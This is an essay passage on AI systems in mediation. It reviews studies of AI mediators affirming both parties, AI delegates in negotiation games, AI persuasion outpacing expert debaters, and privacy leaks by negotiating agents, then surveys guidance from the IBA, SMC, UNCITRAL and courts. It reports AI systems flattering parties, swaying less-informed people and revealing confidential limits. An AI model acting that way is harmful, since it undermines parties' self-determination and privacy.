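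Bergen and Kraus tested private preparation for mediation. They gave 38 students a dispute between roommates about chores, guests and noise, and had each talk for eight to ten minutes with either a GPT-4o system or a professional mediator. Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome rose in both groups. But 36.6% of the AI's messages contained affirmation, compared with 18.9% of the professionals', and afterwards the students who had talked with the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important, while the others rated them as less important. This may be a sign of entrenchment, since a system that privately tells both roommates how reasonable they are may leave each less willing to give way.

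The researchers then rewrote the prompts to make the system less approving and more ready to challenge vague answers, and the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%. The ease of this fix shows how much power the person who writes an AI mediator's instructions has. That person could also make the system challenge one party and flatter the other by changing a few lines.

### Advice or a delegate

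A party can also bring its own AI. Zhu and colleagues had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each chip had a private value to each player, so a good trade could leave both traders better off. Everyone played three games, each with a different form of help from the same model:

- an adviser suggested a move, which the player could change;
- a coach commented on the move the player had planned;
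- a delegate made the move, and the player could not stop it.

Players could also ignore the help. When asked which form they would want in future, 44% chose the adviser and 19% the delegate. Yet only access to the delegate seemed to raise the group's gains, by 8.4 percentage points of the maximum possible. People in an earlier experiment without AI achieved 53.7% of that maximum. The paper's abstract calls this increase significant, but its *p*-value is 0.10 after correction for the three comparisons, so it is only suggestive. The design also put the adviser and the coach at a disadvantage, because the model took about ten seconds of a 60-second turn to answer, which left players less time to consider its answer.

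Zhu and colleagues blame a "human filter", meaning that players changed or ignored good proposals and went back to cautious, even-looking swaps. This was a mistake in the game because the researchers had fixed the value of every chip, but in a mediation nobody else can decide what a term is worth to a party. If the subcontractor turns down $38,000 because the contractor won't admit that his site manager gave the order, she may be losing money for no benefit, or the admission may be worth more to her than the difference. Self-determination protects a party's freedom to filter proposals in this way, even though doing so lowered scores in the game.

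An AI agent with power to accept offers takes away that protection. If both sides use one, they are back to promising to honour a result they have not seen. Zhu and colleagues suggest a veto window, a period in which the user can cancel what the agent has done. For settlements, a better rule would let the agent bargain without limit but allow only the party to accept, after reading the terms.

### Persuasion by a neutral

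Parties can refuse any proposal, but a persuasive system may talk them out of refusing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a policy before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. The AI shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. In the fourth, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, while professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence.

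The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it no longer outperformed debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

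These findings don't transfer directly to a mediator. Every persuader in the experiments had instructions to argue for one position, whereas a mediator should have no preferred outcome. The participants had no money of their own in dispute, no lawyer and no opponent to contradict what they read. The contractor has a strong reason to doubt a message if accepting it would cost him $10,000, and he may have a lawyer who tells him to doubt it.

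However, a system that aims for settlement does have a position. It can urge both parties to settle, and will have more success with whoever yields more easily. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4. The less informed party in a mediation may likewise make most of the concessions, even if the system treats both sides identically.

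Five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A voter loses little by changing her mind back, but a subcontractor who signed a settlement that day is still bound by it. A few days between the final proposal and the signature would give her time to ask someone else. The experiment did not measure opinions between the end of the conversation and the follow-up, so it cannot show how many days would be enough. There is better evidence for limiting the length and speed of a machine's messages.

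### One system and two private conversations

Mediators often meet each side alone, because people say things in private that would weaken their bargaining position if the other side heard them. The subcontractor might admit that she would take $32,000 because she has wages to pay on Friday, and the contractor might say he would pay $40,000. Under the Model Standards, a mediator may not convey such information "directly or indirectly" without the consent of the person who gave it.

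Indirect disclosure is hard to avoid when the same person or model knows both parties' limits. Suppose the parties know that the system always proposes the midpoint, and it proposes $36,000. The subcontractor can double that and subtract her own limit of $32,000 to learn that the contractor's is $40,000. Since she isn't bound to accept the proposal, she can hold out for that amount. A safer tool would report only that the two limits overlap and leave the parties to find the price. An ordinary program can make that comparison without conversing with the parties, so it can't accidentally tell them more.

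Language models sometimes reveal confidential information. In *MAGPIE* (2025), a test of privacy in simulated negotiations, agents based on GPT-4 fully revealed 11.0% of their private information and partly revealed another 48.8% when nobody had told them what was sensitive. GPT-4 is an old model and the agents were negotiators, not mediators, but a hint is enough to do damage in either role. Using separate copies of the system for the two parties would prevent most leaks. But a mediator finds trades by comparing what the parties care about, and neither copy could compare the contractor's concern for his reputation with the subcontractor's concern for prompt payment.

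The Model Standards forbid a mediator to take on another role in the same case without the parties' consent. If mediation fails and the dispute goes to arbitration, a system that received the subcontractor's admission about Friday's wages should not help draft the award. The operator should be able to show that the drafting system never had access to the mediation conversations. The same separation should apply to files that a party uploads to a simulator before bringing a claim.

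### Where the alternative is no mediator

Tan and colleagues argue for AI mediation where a mediator costs more than the dispute is worth or too few trained people are available. For example, two neighbours who disagree about a $400 fence will not pay a professional several hundred dollars an hour. Professional mediators also skip some preparation in the cases they take. Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% skipped substantive conversations before the session in civil cases and 61% did so in family cases.

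For the neighbours, an AI mediator should be compared with arguing alone. Hale and Gratch's results suggest that it might keep the argument calmer, though they do not establish that it would produce more agreements. If its proposal is useless, the neighbours can ignore it and will have lost only an evening, so the case for access is stronger in mediation than in arbitration.

The argument supports offering an AI mediator as an extra, but it is much weaker if a court or company makes people use one before they can see a judge or manager. *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR* raises the possibility of a two-tiered system, presumably one in which people with money would get a human mediator and everyone else would get software. Whether that would be worse than the current system depends on whether the software reaches people who now get nothing or replaces mediators whom courts already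 provide for free.

### Limits suited to mediation

Most guidance starts with disclosure. The International Bar Association's *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* (IBA, 2025) include a sample statement for telling the other participants that someone has used AI or will use it. The Singapore Mediation Centre's guide to prompts (SMC, 2026) has the mediator say that she assesses the output independently and will name her tools on request. A party deciding whether to trust a proposal also needs to know whether a machine wrote it, what material the machine had, whether the machine has also communicated with the other side, and what its operator told it to achieve.

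Parties must be able to refuse an AI tool with little disadvantage to themselves. Virginia Courts' *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology* advises mediators to get every party's informed consent and to let parties opt out of mediation if any use of technology makes them uncomfortable. That leaves a reluctant party to choose between accepting the technology and giving up mediation. Where a human mediator is already present, the party should be able to refuse the tool and keep the mediator. The system should not report to a judge or the other side which party turned down its proposal.

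The Model Standards already forbid mediators from undermining self-determination to raise settlement rates. A machine can break that rule without anyone intending it. Suppose an online marketplace offers free AI mediation and its engineers keep whichever version closes the most disputes. After a year, the system may have learned to tire customers out. Publishing its instructions would not reveal this, because they would still require neutrality. An outside tester could give the system cases in which one party plainly ought to walk away, and count how often it advises that party to do so. A presentation on UNCITRAL's website (2026) lists independent testing with published results, comparable to a food label, among the options for regulating AI in mediation. It also suggests separate standards for preparing a case and for live sessions. The EU's AI Act may cover some of these systems, but only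 where the proceedings produce legal effects.

Parties also need access to a person, mainly because some will not understand what is happening and will not say so. Under the Model Standards, a mediator should find out why a party seems to have difficulty following the process or the options, and make adjustments. A person on the telephone can hear a long silence that may signal confusion, while a chat system that receives "ok" moves on to the next term. At the least, each party should be able to reach a person with authority to pause the mediation, and that person should speak to any party without a lawyer who is about to give up a large claim.

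A help button is not enough protection when one party has much more power than the other. An AI mediator that proposes terms does little harm between two contractors with lawyers. But an employee bargaining with her employer may accept the first figure it proposes because she fears losing her job, and a tenant may do the same because she fears losing her home. They should have independent advice and several days before a settlement binds them. Domestic abuse is the clearest case for keeping a person in charge from the start. The Model Standards require a mediator who becomes aware of it to take appropriate steps, including ending the mediation if necessary. A system that only reads text may never detect the abuse, because it cannot tell whether a woman who agrees to every proposal is content or has her husband standing behind her. A trained person should speak to each party alone before any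 software is involved.
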